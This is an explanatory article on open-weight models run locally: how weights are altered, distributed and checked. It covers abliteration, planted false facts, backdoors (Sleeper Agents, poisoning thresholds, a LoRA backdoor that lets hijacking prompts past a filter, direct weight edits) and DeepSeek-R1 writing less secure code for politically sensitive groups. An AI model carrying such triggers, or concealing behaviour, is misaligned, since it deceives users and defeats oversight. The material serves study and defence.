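# Locally run open-weight language models: what users can and cannot know about changes to the weights

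## What a downloaded model contains and who handles it before the user

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Its output depends mostly on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or a paid connection. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer (the organisation that trained and first released it) also publishes the training data and code. Well-known families include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi. Users can run a downloaded model on their own computers without an account or further contact with the developer.

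People who download an open-weight model can also change it and publish the result. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that closed models tend to come out of a fairly centralised process, while an open-weight model has often passed through several parties in more than one country, each of which may have altered it. The user receives a file of several gigabytes and perhaps a page of description. How much the user can find out about earlier changes depends on what is in the file and who has handled it.

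### What the weights are and how people change them

The weights are numbers stored in large tables called matrices. The model turns its input into lists of numbers and multiplies these by one matrix after another, with some other arithmetic in between, to produce a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text so that the probabilities fit the text better. Nobody picks the individual weights, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself.

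Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and can change every weight slightly. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Anyone with suitable hardware can then fine-tune the released model again, for example to teach it legal vocabulary or to stop it from refusing requests.

An adapter is a cheaper way to a similar end. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves an original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

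W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, holds 131,072, less than one per cent as many. People share adapters as small separate files. They can also add BA into W permanently, which produces a full set of weights with no visible sign of the adapter.

Merging combines models that share an architecture, with no further training. The simplest version is a weighted average of two parent models' weights, W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, where α sets how much each parent contributes. The parents may themselves be merges of other people's fine-tuned models, so a merged model's ancestry can quickly become complicated.

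Quantization makes a model small enough to fit on the user's computer. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025) describes it as a compression process that converts weights from high to low precision to save memory and computation. A simple scheme takes 32 weights at a time and stores one shared scale, s, for the block. It replaces each weight w with a whole number, q = round(w/s), small enough to fit in 4 bits, and the program that runs the model later recovers roughly s × q. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.073 becomes 4 and comes back as 0.08. Counting the shared scale, each weight takes 4.5 bits instead of the original 16. Rounding changes nearly every number in the model, so a quantized copy differs from the original even when the person who made it did nothing else, and a mismatch alone is not a sign of tampering.

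A model that someone makes from another by fine-tuning, editing, merging or conversion is a derivative.

### The file and the program that runs it

Most people who run models at home get them in GGUF, a single-file format that holds the weights and everything else a program needs to run them. The file starts with a header and a table of metadata, followed by a table that lists the matrices, some padding, and the weights (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). The metadata include the model's architecture, the tokenizer (the list of tokens and the rules for splitting text into them), and the chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives.

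The main alternative is safetensors, a weight-file format designed so that loading it cannot run code. Developers commonly use it for their own releases and put the tokenizer and the template in separate files.

A runtime is the program that loads the file and runs the model. The open-source llama.cpp is the best-known engine, and Ollama and LM Studio make it easier to get and use models. The runtime reads the file's header, finds the matrices and copies them into the memory of the computer or its graphics card. When the user sends a message, the runtime passes the whole conversation through the chat template, which marks who wrote each message and sometimes adds standing instructions. The tokenizer splits the result into tokens. The runtime then does the matrix multiplications, picks the next token from the resulting probabilities, appends it and repeats until the model produces an end marker.

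None of these steps compares the weights with the developer's originals, which the runtime does not have. The template also runs before every reply, outside the user's view, so somebody who edits it can change a model's answers without changing the weights. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*.

### From the developer to a laptop

For example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small model that Microsoft released in 2024, has 3.8 billion weights. They fill about 7.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only a little over 2 gigabytes at 4.5 bits each, small enough for an ordinary laptop to run.

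Microsoft trains the model and uploads the full-precision weights to its account on Hugging Face, the largest hub (a site that hosts models for download). At this stage, only Microsoft or someone who has broken into its systems can change anything. A visitor sees Microsoft's name and a model card, which is the publisher's description on the download page.

Next someone, most often a volunteer or a small company, converts the weights to GGUF and quantizes them, usually in several sizes. Fogel and colleagues observe that developers typically release full-precision weights and leave community members to make the quantized files that people deploy, which creates "an implicit chain of trust" between them. Whoever does the conversion has the entire model on their own machine, where the user doesn't see what they do to it. They could fine-tune it first, merge an adapter into it or rewrite the template,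 and the output would still be a GGUF file of the expected size.

Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), a report on activity on its own site, shows that developers rarely do the conversion themselves. According to the summary in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the site held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, and Qwen had published 54 of them, or roughly one in 530. In a passage quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, the same report ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and fine-tuning-ready builds, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the site.

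The converter then uploads the file and becomes its publisher, the account a user downloads from. The publisher chooses the name, writes the model card and can replace the file later at the same address. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of quantized models that do not work, cites GGUF copies of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from four accounts, none of them Microsoft's: bartowski, QuantFactory, neopolita and lm-kit. Someone searching the hub sees nearly identical names with download counts, and Fogel and colleagues point out that people treat a high count as an informal sign of safety. The count is weak evidence of safety because most earlier downloaders had no better way to check the file than the next user does. The hub itself stores the file and could in principle serve a different one.

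The last party to handle the model before the user is the maker of the application that runs it. Ollama fetches a model from its own library in response to one typed command, and LM Studio offers a search box. The maker of an application can decide which publisher's copy appears first, repackage the file or add standing instructions of its own. The user may see only a model's name in a menu. In a Windows Central article, *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, Hunt (2026) put the whole set-up at about five minutes. Such ease is recent and, for most purposes, welcome. When llama.cpp's makers joined Hugging Face in February, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, remarked that packaging for users had mostly been left to Ollama and LM Studio. The move put the largest hub and the best-known engine under one company.

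Once the file is on the laptop, it stays the same until the user deletes or replaces it. A company that finds a fault in a closed model can patch or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have recalled. It had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. Similarly, if a volunteer who published a converted model discovers a problem and takes the page down, the copies already on people's machines still work, and their owners may never hear about the problem.

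### How many people run models locally, and why

Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found 3,273,389. Each repository is one download page with its files. For comparison, Lambert and Brand (2026) put the number of mainline open models from leading developers, which the rest of the ecosystem builds on, at about 1,500.

A large share of the models available to run locally are in GGUF format. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026 (one repository usually offers several sizes) and found that GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantized models there. Delangue (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, gave a similar total of 176,000 public GGUF models in May. He reported that about 9,200 new ones appeared each month in March and April, up from about 5,100 a month over the preceding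 winter.

According to The AI Wire's account of the summer report, 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. A user who picks an obscure model, unlike one who picks a popular model, may be among the first few dozen people to run it.

People are much harder to count than files, partly because a model running offline sends no usage data. Download totals do not show the number of users, since one person or automated system can download the same file many times. Ollama (2026) announced in July that it had 8.9 million monthly active developers and almost a million new installs a week, but these are the company's own figures from a funding announcement, and the developer count appears to include people who use its cloud service. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025, many of whom presumably never run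 a language model at home. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* found in a May 2026 survey that 79% of 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications used open models, though these models can also run on rented servers. It seems safe to say that millions of people run models locally, but any more exact number would be a guess.

Users' reasons for running models locally are better documented. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that members wanted control over their data, privacy, offline access and low running costs. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Cost and privacy were also the top reasons among developers in the survey that Mozilla published with SlashData.

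*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), which examined what happens to prompts inside consumer runtimes, accepts that running a model locally removes an important outside party, the cloud provider, but argues that confidentiality then depends on the software on the user's own machine. Although the user no longer has to trust a company with their conversations, they now have to trust whoever made the model file.

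Another motive is the wish for a model that refuses less. Developers seldom publish "uncensored" versions of their own models, so a user who wants one usually has to get a derivative from somebody else. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Some are very popular. In August 2026, a Hugging Face listing showed 2.39 million downloads for an uncensored version of a Qwen model from an account called HauhauCS. A user who downloads such a model knows that somebody has changed the weights, and wants that change, but cannot easily tell whether it was the only one.

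### Integrity, provenance and behavioural assurance

A user who asks whether a downloaded model is "genuine" or "safe" could mean several things, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

A file has integrity if it is identical to the one its publisher released. Integrity is the easiest property to establish, because a computer can calculate a short fingerprint from all the bytes in the file and compare it with the fingerprint the publisher lists. If a user downloads neopolita's copy of Phi-3.5-mini and the fingerprints match, the user has the bytes that neopolita uploaded. The match doesn't show what happened to the weights before the upload, so a model deliberately altered before then would also pass the check.

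Provenance is evidence of who made a model, what they made it from, and how. For the Phi copy, it would have to connect the file to Microsoft's release and account for the conversion in between. Signatures and signed build records can supply some of this evidence, but most users have only what the publisher wrote on the model's page, which is often incomplete or wrong. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical metadata field missing or incorrect.

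Behavioural assurance is evidence about what the model will do. Good provenance helps, since a user may have reason to trust Microsoft and no particular reason to trust a stranger, but it cannot replace evidence about behaviour. A model can give bad advice even if it is fully documented, or behave well even if its origin is unknown. Even the developer, who knows the full history of the weights, cannot list the answers the model will give.

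These three are closer together in ordinary open-source software because it has source code. Programmers write instructions that other programmers can read, and a tool called a compiler turns them into the file that runs. A reviewer can look up what the program does when it opens a document or contacts a server, and can see which lines a proposed change alters. For some projects, an outsider can also rebuild the program from source and check that it matches the published file byte for byte. Malicious code still sometimes gets past reviewers.

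Weights have no readable source code. Comparing two versions produces a list of the numbers that differ, possibly billions of them, but the list doesn't show how the differences affect the model's answers. The nearest thing to source code is the training data together with the training program, and developers often don't publish these. *When Models Meet Users* cites another study, which found that developers had disclosed the training datasets for 14% of 159,000 Hugging Face models. Even with full disclosure, an outsider would have difficulty reproducing the weights. Repeating the training of a large model can cost millions of dollars, and small differences in hardware and in the order of calculations usually lead to different weights.

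## Which changes are made to models, and which are disclosed

A modification is any change to a developer's release that can alter what the model writes, including fine-tuning, merging, quantization and edits to the chat template. Most modifications are harmless, and people often download a particular copy because of them.

To fully disclose a change to a model, a publisher has to describe its effects as well as the change itself. The description "fine-tuned on legal documents" may be true, but a reader can't learn from it that the model has also stopped refusing dangerous requests.

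A change to a model's weights can be always active or conditional. A conditional change makes the model treat the same request differently because of something that should be irrelevant, such as a stray phrase elsewhere in the conversation. Testers are much more likely to notice a change that is always active.

A wrong answer does the same damage whether or not the person who changed the model intended that effect on the user, but intent affects what else the user should expect from the same source.

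Common changes give quite different combinations of answers:

| Change | Disclosed? | Always active? | Effect on the user intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Usually, in the file name | Yes | Smaller size yes, altered answers no |
| Removal of refusals | The removal yes, side effects rarely | Yes | The removal yes, side effects no |
| Harmless fine-tuning that weakens safeguards | The fine-tuning yes, the weakening rarely | Yes | No |
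| A planted false fact | No | Yes, whenever the subject comes up | Yes |
| A planted backdoor | No | No, it needs a trigger | Yes |
| A flaw from the developer's own training | Rarely | Varies | Often unknown |

Disclosure is patchy even for popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found safety-specific fields in the cards of 376 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, often mixed into general text. The problem is worse for derivatives of derivatives, since each publisher can pass on only what the previous one wrote down. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads go to models at least two derivations from an original.

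### Uncensored models and their side effects

The maker of an "uncensored" model has removed or weakened the refusals that the developer trained into the original. Makers have good reason to disclose this change, because it is why people download the model.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of them. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the models and nobody measured its accuracy. Producers released an average of about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when Heretic, a tool that automates the removal of censorship, came into use, and about 338 a month after that. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026,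 compared with about 600 in 2024.

Most people who remove refusals from models do not also make the compressed copies. 10a Labs found that only 24% of producers also redistributed models, while a single account, mradermacher, had published 36% of the copies. Someone who downloads such a copy therefore relies on at least two other people as well as the developer. For 21% of the original modified models, the metadata did not indicate the technique, so a user may know that someone removed the refusals but not how.

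The best-known technique is abliteration. As a model reads a request, its layers produce long lists of numbers. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) traces the method to a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in open-weight chat models depends on a single direction, roughly a pattern, in those numbers. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce this pattern. The edit adds no knowledge, but it lets the model use what it already knows to answer requests it would have refused. Other producers fine-tune the model on examples that contain no refusals, or merge it with a model that is already uncensored.

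For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face by keyword for uncensored models and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads, up to 9 September 2025. The keywords included "roleplay", so some of these models may not have been uncensored in any strong sense. To measure how well the modifications work, Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five originals. Nearly all the requests were plain, with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 classified the answers, and its judgements of whether they were compliant matched Sokhansanj's own for 99.7% of a sample of 300.

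On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the originals with 19.2%. Model size made no systematic difference. Compliance with requests in the "harmful instructions" category rose from almost zero to over 75%. The originals varied considerably, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B complying with 39% of requests and none of the others with more than 18%. Twenty models are a small sample of 8,608, and the selection favoured large and recent ones, but the gap between modified and original models is too wide for this to explain it. Readers who need the exact figures can check the two-page correction by Sokhansanj that the journal *Future Internet* published in January 2026.

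Sokhansanj concluded that removing safeguards reduces capability only slightly, partly because the modified models returned errors or nonsense in only about 3% of cases. That test is easy to pass, since a model can write fluent, relevant answers and still have become worse in ways that matter to users.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found that abliteration lowered a model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, by 7.1 points. Scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and instruction-following moved by at most one point. Abliteration also reduced the share of summaries that sanitised their source, sometimes by leaving out crucial details of an offence, from 12.3% to 3.7%. A court clerk may well get more faithful summaries from the edited model.

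Fafuła looked for side effects of abliteration in a task that the original models never refused. A model from Google's Gemma family, a Qwen model and the abliterated version of each received identical briefings on 60 Warsaw stocks for each of 18 weeks and predicted whether each stock would rise or fall. Each of the four models answered five times per stock per week, giving 21,600 predictions in all.

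The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words of doubt than the originals when the prompt required them to criticise their own decisions, down from 3.68 to 2.73 per hundred words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. The confidence they stated as a number fell slightly in Gemma and rose clearly in Qwen. None of the models could beat the market, so the added optimism did not reflect greater skill.

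This is good evidence that the edit changes more than refusals, because the two versions of each model were given the same inputs. It doesn't establish that abliterated models are overoptimistic about, say, medical symptoms, because Fafuła tested only one task in one language, and both edited models came from one publisher, huihui-ai. There is also anecdotal evidence of a more worrying effect. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement, and he worried about what this could do to a user with no other social contact. Nobody seems to have measured how common such responses are.

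The card for huihui-ai's *Qwen3-14B-abliterated* shows how far disclosure usually goes. It names the original model and the method, calls the implementation crude, and warns of "sensitive, controversial, or inappropriate content". It also gives a test result in which the edited model was counted as complying with all 320 harmful instructions and the original with 246 (77%). The original's rate is so high that the test probably counts many evasive answers as compliance, and huihui-ai describes the test as only a simple judgment. The card has no figures on truthfulness, optimism or expressed doubt, which huihui-ai may never have measured.

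End users may not see even this much information, because those who use a model through an application have no particular reason to visit the model's page. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model, including Telegram chatbots for people with no technical background.

### Changes that nobody intended

An uncensored model at least has a label. Other publishers weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to, and so have nothing to disclose.

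In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could compromise a model's safety even when the person doing it did not intend to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites that work and several later studies for the claim that just 100 harmless examples can severely degrade safety. Screening the data for toxic content would not remove these examples, because they contain none.

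*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that He et al. showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens a model's safety training more if the examples resemble harmful ones inside the model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in models that take speech as input. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings chosen for this resemblance raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That is a worst case from deliberately selected data, and an ordinary hobbyist's dataset would probably have a smaller effect. The fine-tuned models still detected that requests were harmful but no longer refused them. Recognising harm and refusing therefore seem to be separable, which would also help to explain why abliteration works.

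In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this side effect emergent misalignment. *Safety Offset Learning* also cites work by Cloud and colleagues in which a model passed on behavioural traits through training data that seemed unrelated to them. A publisher who reads through a dataset and finds nothing objectionable therefore can't be sure that a model trained on it will behave acceptably.

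These results make it risky to assume that a derivative inherits its parent's safety record. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tampered with 21 popular open-weight models and could get past the safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Those were deliberate attacks, but they suggest that no developer has yet made safeguards that survive every downstream change. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes how an organisation using somebody else's fine-tuned model has to decide whether to deploy, block or patch it without knowing fully how the supplier made it. An individual at home has the same problem and fewer ways to test the model.

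Unintended changes can also occur outside the weights. When Fafuła first ran the abliterated Gemma, the model's repository contained an older chat template than Google's, which garbled the standing instructions before they reached the model. Fafuła noticed only after checking the text token by token, and discarded the whole run. The mistake was probably accidental. An ordinary user would have seen the model follow instructions a little oddly without knowing why.

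### A false fact planted on purpose

In 2023 Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of Mithril Security, a French start-up, set out to show that someone could do this deliberately. *PoisonGPT* describes how they changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first landed on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin.

The researchers who made PoisonGPT used a published method, Rank-One Model Editing, which in effect merges a rank-one adapter, the smallest possible, into a matrix. They then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h" in the real name. The page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but didn't mention the edit, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023).

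Huynh and Hardouin compared the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found a 0.1% difference in accuracy. They took this as a sign that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. That is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it, because a benchmark about toxic language is unlikely to include questions about the moon. A broad test of factual knowledge would have been better evidence, though even that could easily have missed a single altered fact.

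The practical harm was slight. The model was downloaded over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, and Huynh told Vice that most of the downloaders probably knew what it was. The look-alike name would have fooled only people who misread or mistyped it, since only EleutherAI can upload to its real account. Hugging Face's spokesperson pointed out that Mithril had a commercial interest, as it was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from, but agreed that existing ways of examining models can miss important behaviour.

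PoisonGPT's planted fact belongs with the changes that are always active, though it is a hard case because the false answer appeared only when the subject came up. The model gave that answer to anyone who asked, with no secret phrase, so a tester who happened to try the question would have caught it. With a backdoor, the same tester could ask the same question and get the right answer because the trigger was missing. The planted fact was hard to discover because there were an enormous number of other facts a tester might have checked instead.

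### A trait of the developer's own release

Downloading only the developer's original weights rules out changes by other people, but not traits that the developer's own training introduced. Strictly speaking, these traits are not modifications, since there is no earlier release to compare them with, but they raise the same questions for the user.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. It set the model 50 coding tasks and used 121 combinations of terms in the standing instructions to describe whom the code was for. It ran each task five times under each combination, which produced 30,250 answers. A second language model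 scored the code for security, and was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a human's scores on 85 answers.

With no added terms, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%, a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike described as almost 50%. Mentions of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. None of these terms was relevant to the tasks.

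The Tibet figure corresponds to 68 of 250 answers, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. Luck may have inflated it, since it appears to be the most extreme of 121 combinations. Stronger evidence for a real effect is that the terms with significant effects are ones the Chinese government regards as sensitive. Random mistakes by the scoring model would tend to obscure this pattern rather than create it, unless the political terms also affected its scoring.

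CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. In some of these, the visible reasoning included a remark that the group was sensitive, followed by a detailed plan for the task, but the final answer was a one-line apology.

The full R1 model has 671 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer. But DeepSeek also published smaller models, made by training existing ones on R1's answers. CrowdStrike tested one with 70 billion weights, based on Llama, and found much the same effects, often stronger. People with powerful home computers run models of that size, and anyone who chose this one because its base model was American would still have got the trait.

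CrowdStrike said that it lacked the information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggested instead that DeepSeek may have added training to comply with Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The model could then have learned to associate certain groups with something bad, and that association could have led it to write worse code for them. This would be a form of the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues described. The explanation fits the results, but CrowdStrike couldn't test it without access to the training process.

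Someone who suspects sabotage can point to the same results. A saboteur who wanted to harm Tibetan organisations would also want a model whose code was a little less secure when Tibet came up, and would be glad to have the effect look like an accident. The difficulty can be put in terms of odds:

odds of intent after seeing the behaviour = odds before × P(behaviour if intended) / P(behaviour if accidental)

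If the behaviour is about equally likely under both explanations, the fraction is close to 1 and the observation barely changes the odds. A small, noisy effect perhaps counts slightly against sabotage, since a determined saboteur could have produced a larger one. More testing would measure the effect more precisely but would do little to show which explanation is right.

Evidence about intent has to come from other sources, such as training data, internal records or an admission. The intent behind PoisonGPT is known because Huynh and Hardouin published what they had done. Without their article, a user who got the wrong answer about the moon would most likely have taken it for an ordinary mistake by a small, old model.

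## Hidden behaviour stored in the weights

Unlike PoisonGPT, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger in its input switches on behaviour that an attacker has planted. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a model as having learned a conditional instruction to do something harmful whenever the trigger appears. The instruction is a pattern in the weights, like everything else the model has learned, so the file contains no malicious code for a virus scanner to find. The safetensors format doesn't help either, because it doesn't affect what the model writes once loaded.

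### What a backdoor is

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model by its output probabilities. If x is the input, y a possible output and T the trigger, then:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise

The same weights produce both the baseline distribution, p_b, which is how the model normally responds, and the target distribution, p_t, which is how the attacker wants it to respond.

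The input x is everything the model reads, and the user may have typed only a small part of it. An application can add standing instructions and the current date, and a model that browses the web or runs programs also reads the pages it retrieves and the programs' output. A user can therefore trigger a backdoor without typing anything unusual.

Real backdoors fit the definition only roughly, because part of the trigger can be enough to set them off. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained several small models to write a fixed hostile sentence after a five-token trigger, then tried random fragments of the trigger. The 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a single token about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded to fragments less often. Someone is more likely to discover a backdoor by accident if it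 responds to inexact versions of its trigger.

### Why the rest of the model still works

It may seem surprising that someone can add a whole new behaviour to a model without making it worse at everything else. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's total error on its examples. If a fraction ε of the examples contain the trigger and the attacker's chosen response, then:

total error = (1 − ε) × error on normal examples + ε × error on triggered examples

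A model with some capacity to spare can fit both the normal examples and the examples with the trigger, because the trigger makes their inputs different. If the inputs were the same but the outputs differed, the model could improve on one kind of example only by getting worse at the other. Benchmark questions don't contain the trigger, so a benchmark score reflects only the error on normal examples.

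There is some direct evidence that backdoored models process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the rest of the prompt drew on them very little. The separation was weaker in a model with a backdoor for writing insecure code, presumably because that model still needed the prompt to work out what code to write.

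In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured how much spare capacity language models have. Each layer of a model contains thousands of neurons, small units that respond to patterns in the input and influence the output. In an 8-billion-weight Nvidia model and a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, switching off 128 carefully chosen neurons in the last layer had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary text. An attacker can repurpose such dormant neurons without the user noticing any loss in the model's ordinary abilities.

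### Why safety training may not remove it

In work published from 2017, researchers planted the first neural-network backdoors of this kind in image classifiers. Kurita and colleagues extended the idea in 2020 to language models that classify text, according to *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026). Particular words made the poisoned models choose the category the attacker wanted.

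By 2024 most people used chat models, which developers put through safety training before release. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether this training would remove a backdoor. Their models behaved normally until the prompt contained a cue, such as a particular year, and then did something harmful, such as writing insecure code.

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary of the results, three standard methods failed to remove the backdoors: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond to them differently, also made the backdoors harder to detect.

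The definition suggests why. Safety training on inputs without the trigger mostly adjusts p_b, which was already fine, and does little to change p_t. Adversarial training may make the problem worse by finding inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it, and so training the model to respond only to the real trigger.

Further training may still remove a backdoor. Researchers have proposed several removal methods, but Bullwinkel and colleagues consider those that involve retraining too expensive, and too dependent on tuning for each model, to use at scale. A home user is even less likely to attempt them.

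The result also matters for derivatives, because a volunteer could download a backdoored model, fine-tune it on harmless stories and publish it with an honest model card, and the backdoor might still be there. Zeng and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2026), in whose work backdoors planted during a model's original training survived later clean training.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe three ways poisoned examples can get into a model's training data. An attacker can train the model on them and upload it, or put documents on the web that a developer later collects for training. Someone can also use a poisoned dataset without knowing it. The amount of data matters most for the web route, because an attacker who doesn't control the training can contribute only a tiny part of the data.

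Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that poisoning a very small part of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. According to Pallakonda and colleagues, about 250 poisoned documents were enough in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The backdoor caused a denial of service, making the model useless when the trigger appeared. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. A user who downloads only the developer's original release therefore can't rule out a backdoor on the grounds that the developer trained on trillions of tokens.

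A simpler behaviour can require fewer than 250 examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) needed a tenth as many. Lelle trained adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a security filter, which labels each message sent to an AI application as harmless or as an attempt to hijack the application. Lelle started with 546 ordinary training examples and added hijacking attempts that contained a trigger phrase and were labelled "benign".

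With 10 poisoned examples, the filter passed 1.7% of the hijacking attempts that contained the trigger. With 25, it passed all of them. Accuracy on ordinary messages was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained with no poisoned examples. Someone who downloaded this adapter would see a filter that worked, while an attacker who knew the trigger phrase could get any message past it.

Phrases other than the exact trigger could also activate the backdoor. In an adapter with a fully established backdoor, phrases that shared one distinctive word with the trigger activated it 96% of the time on average, compared with 17% for phrases that had a similar structure but lacked the word.

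Lelle repeated the attack on other models. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model needed fewer poisoned examples. Five gave a success rate of 58%, and with 15 the backdoor worked almost every time. Results on Llama 3.2 1B were less consistent, with two of three poisoned adapters reaching between 88% and 97% and the third only 30%. The backdoor also worked more often in larger adapters. With 25 poisoned examples on the original model, adapters of rank 8 averaged 52.8%, while those of ranks 16 and 32 reached 100%. All were about equally accurate on ordinary messages.

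Choosing between two labels is about the easiest behaviour to plant. Pallakonda and colleagues tried a harder one, in which the model secretly adds an action to the work the user requested. They trained Qwen3-4B 161 times with different numbers of clean and poisoned conversations. Training never produced the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, and produced it regularly only from about 1,000.

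Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, since the attack failed in some runs even though nearly half of the data was poisoned. The share probably matters less because clean examples never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

Clean examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned conversations than clean ones, only 7 stayed within that limit.

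Chance also affected how well backdoors worked near the threshold. Four runs with identical data finished with almost the same training error, but their backdoors worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time. Even someone watching the training could not have told from the error whether a backdoor had formed.

### Changing a few weights directly

An attacker who has a model's weights can also edit them directly, without a poisoned dataset. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) reports an extreme case with Phi-2, an older small model from Microsoft. The procedure repeatedly selected the weights that would most increase the chance of a short marker word appearing after a trigger, and adjusted them slightly. It took 300 steps and 332 seconds. The edited model differed from the original in 6,092 of its 2,779,683,840 weights, or about 0.0002%, and wrote the marker when the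 trigger was present.

To look for side effects, Tanveer ran both versions on eight fixed prompts without the trigger. At every position tested, they ranked the same token as the most likely to come next. Tanveer also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

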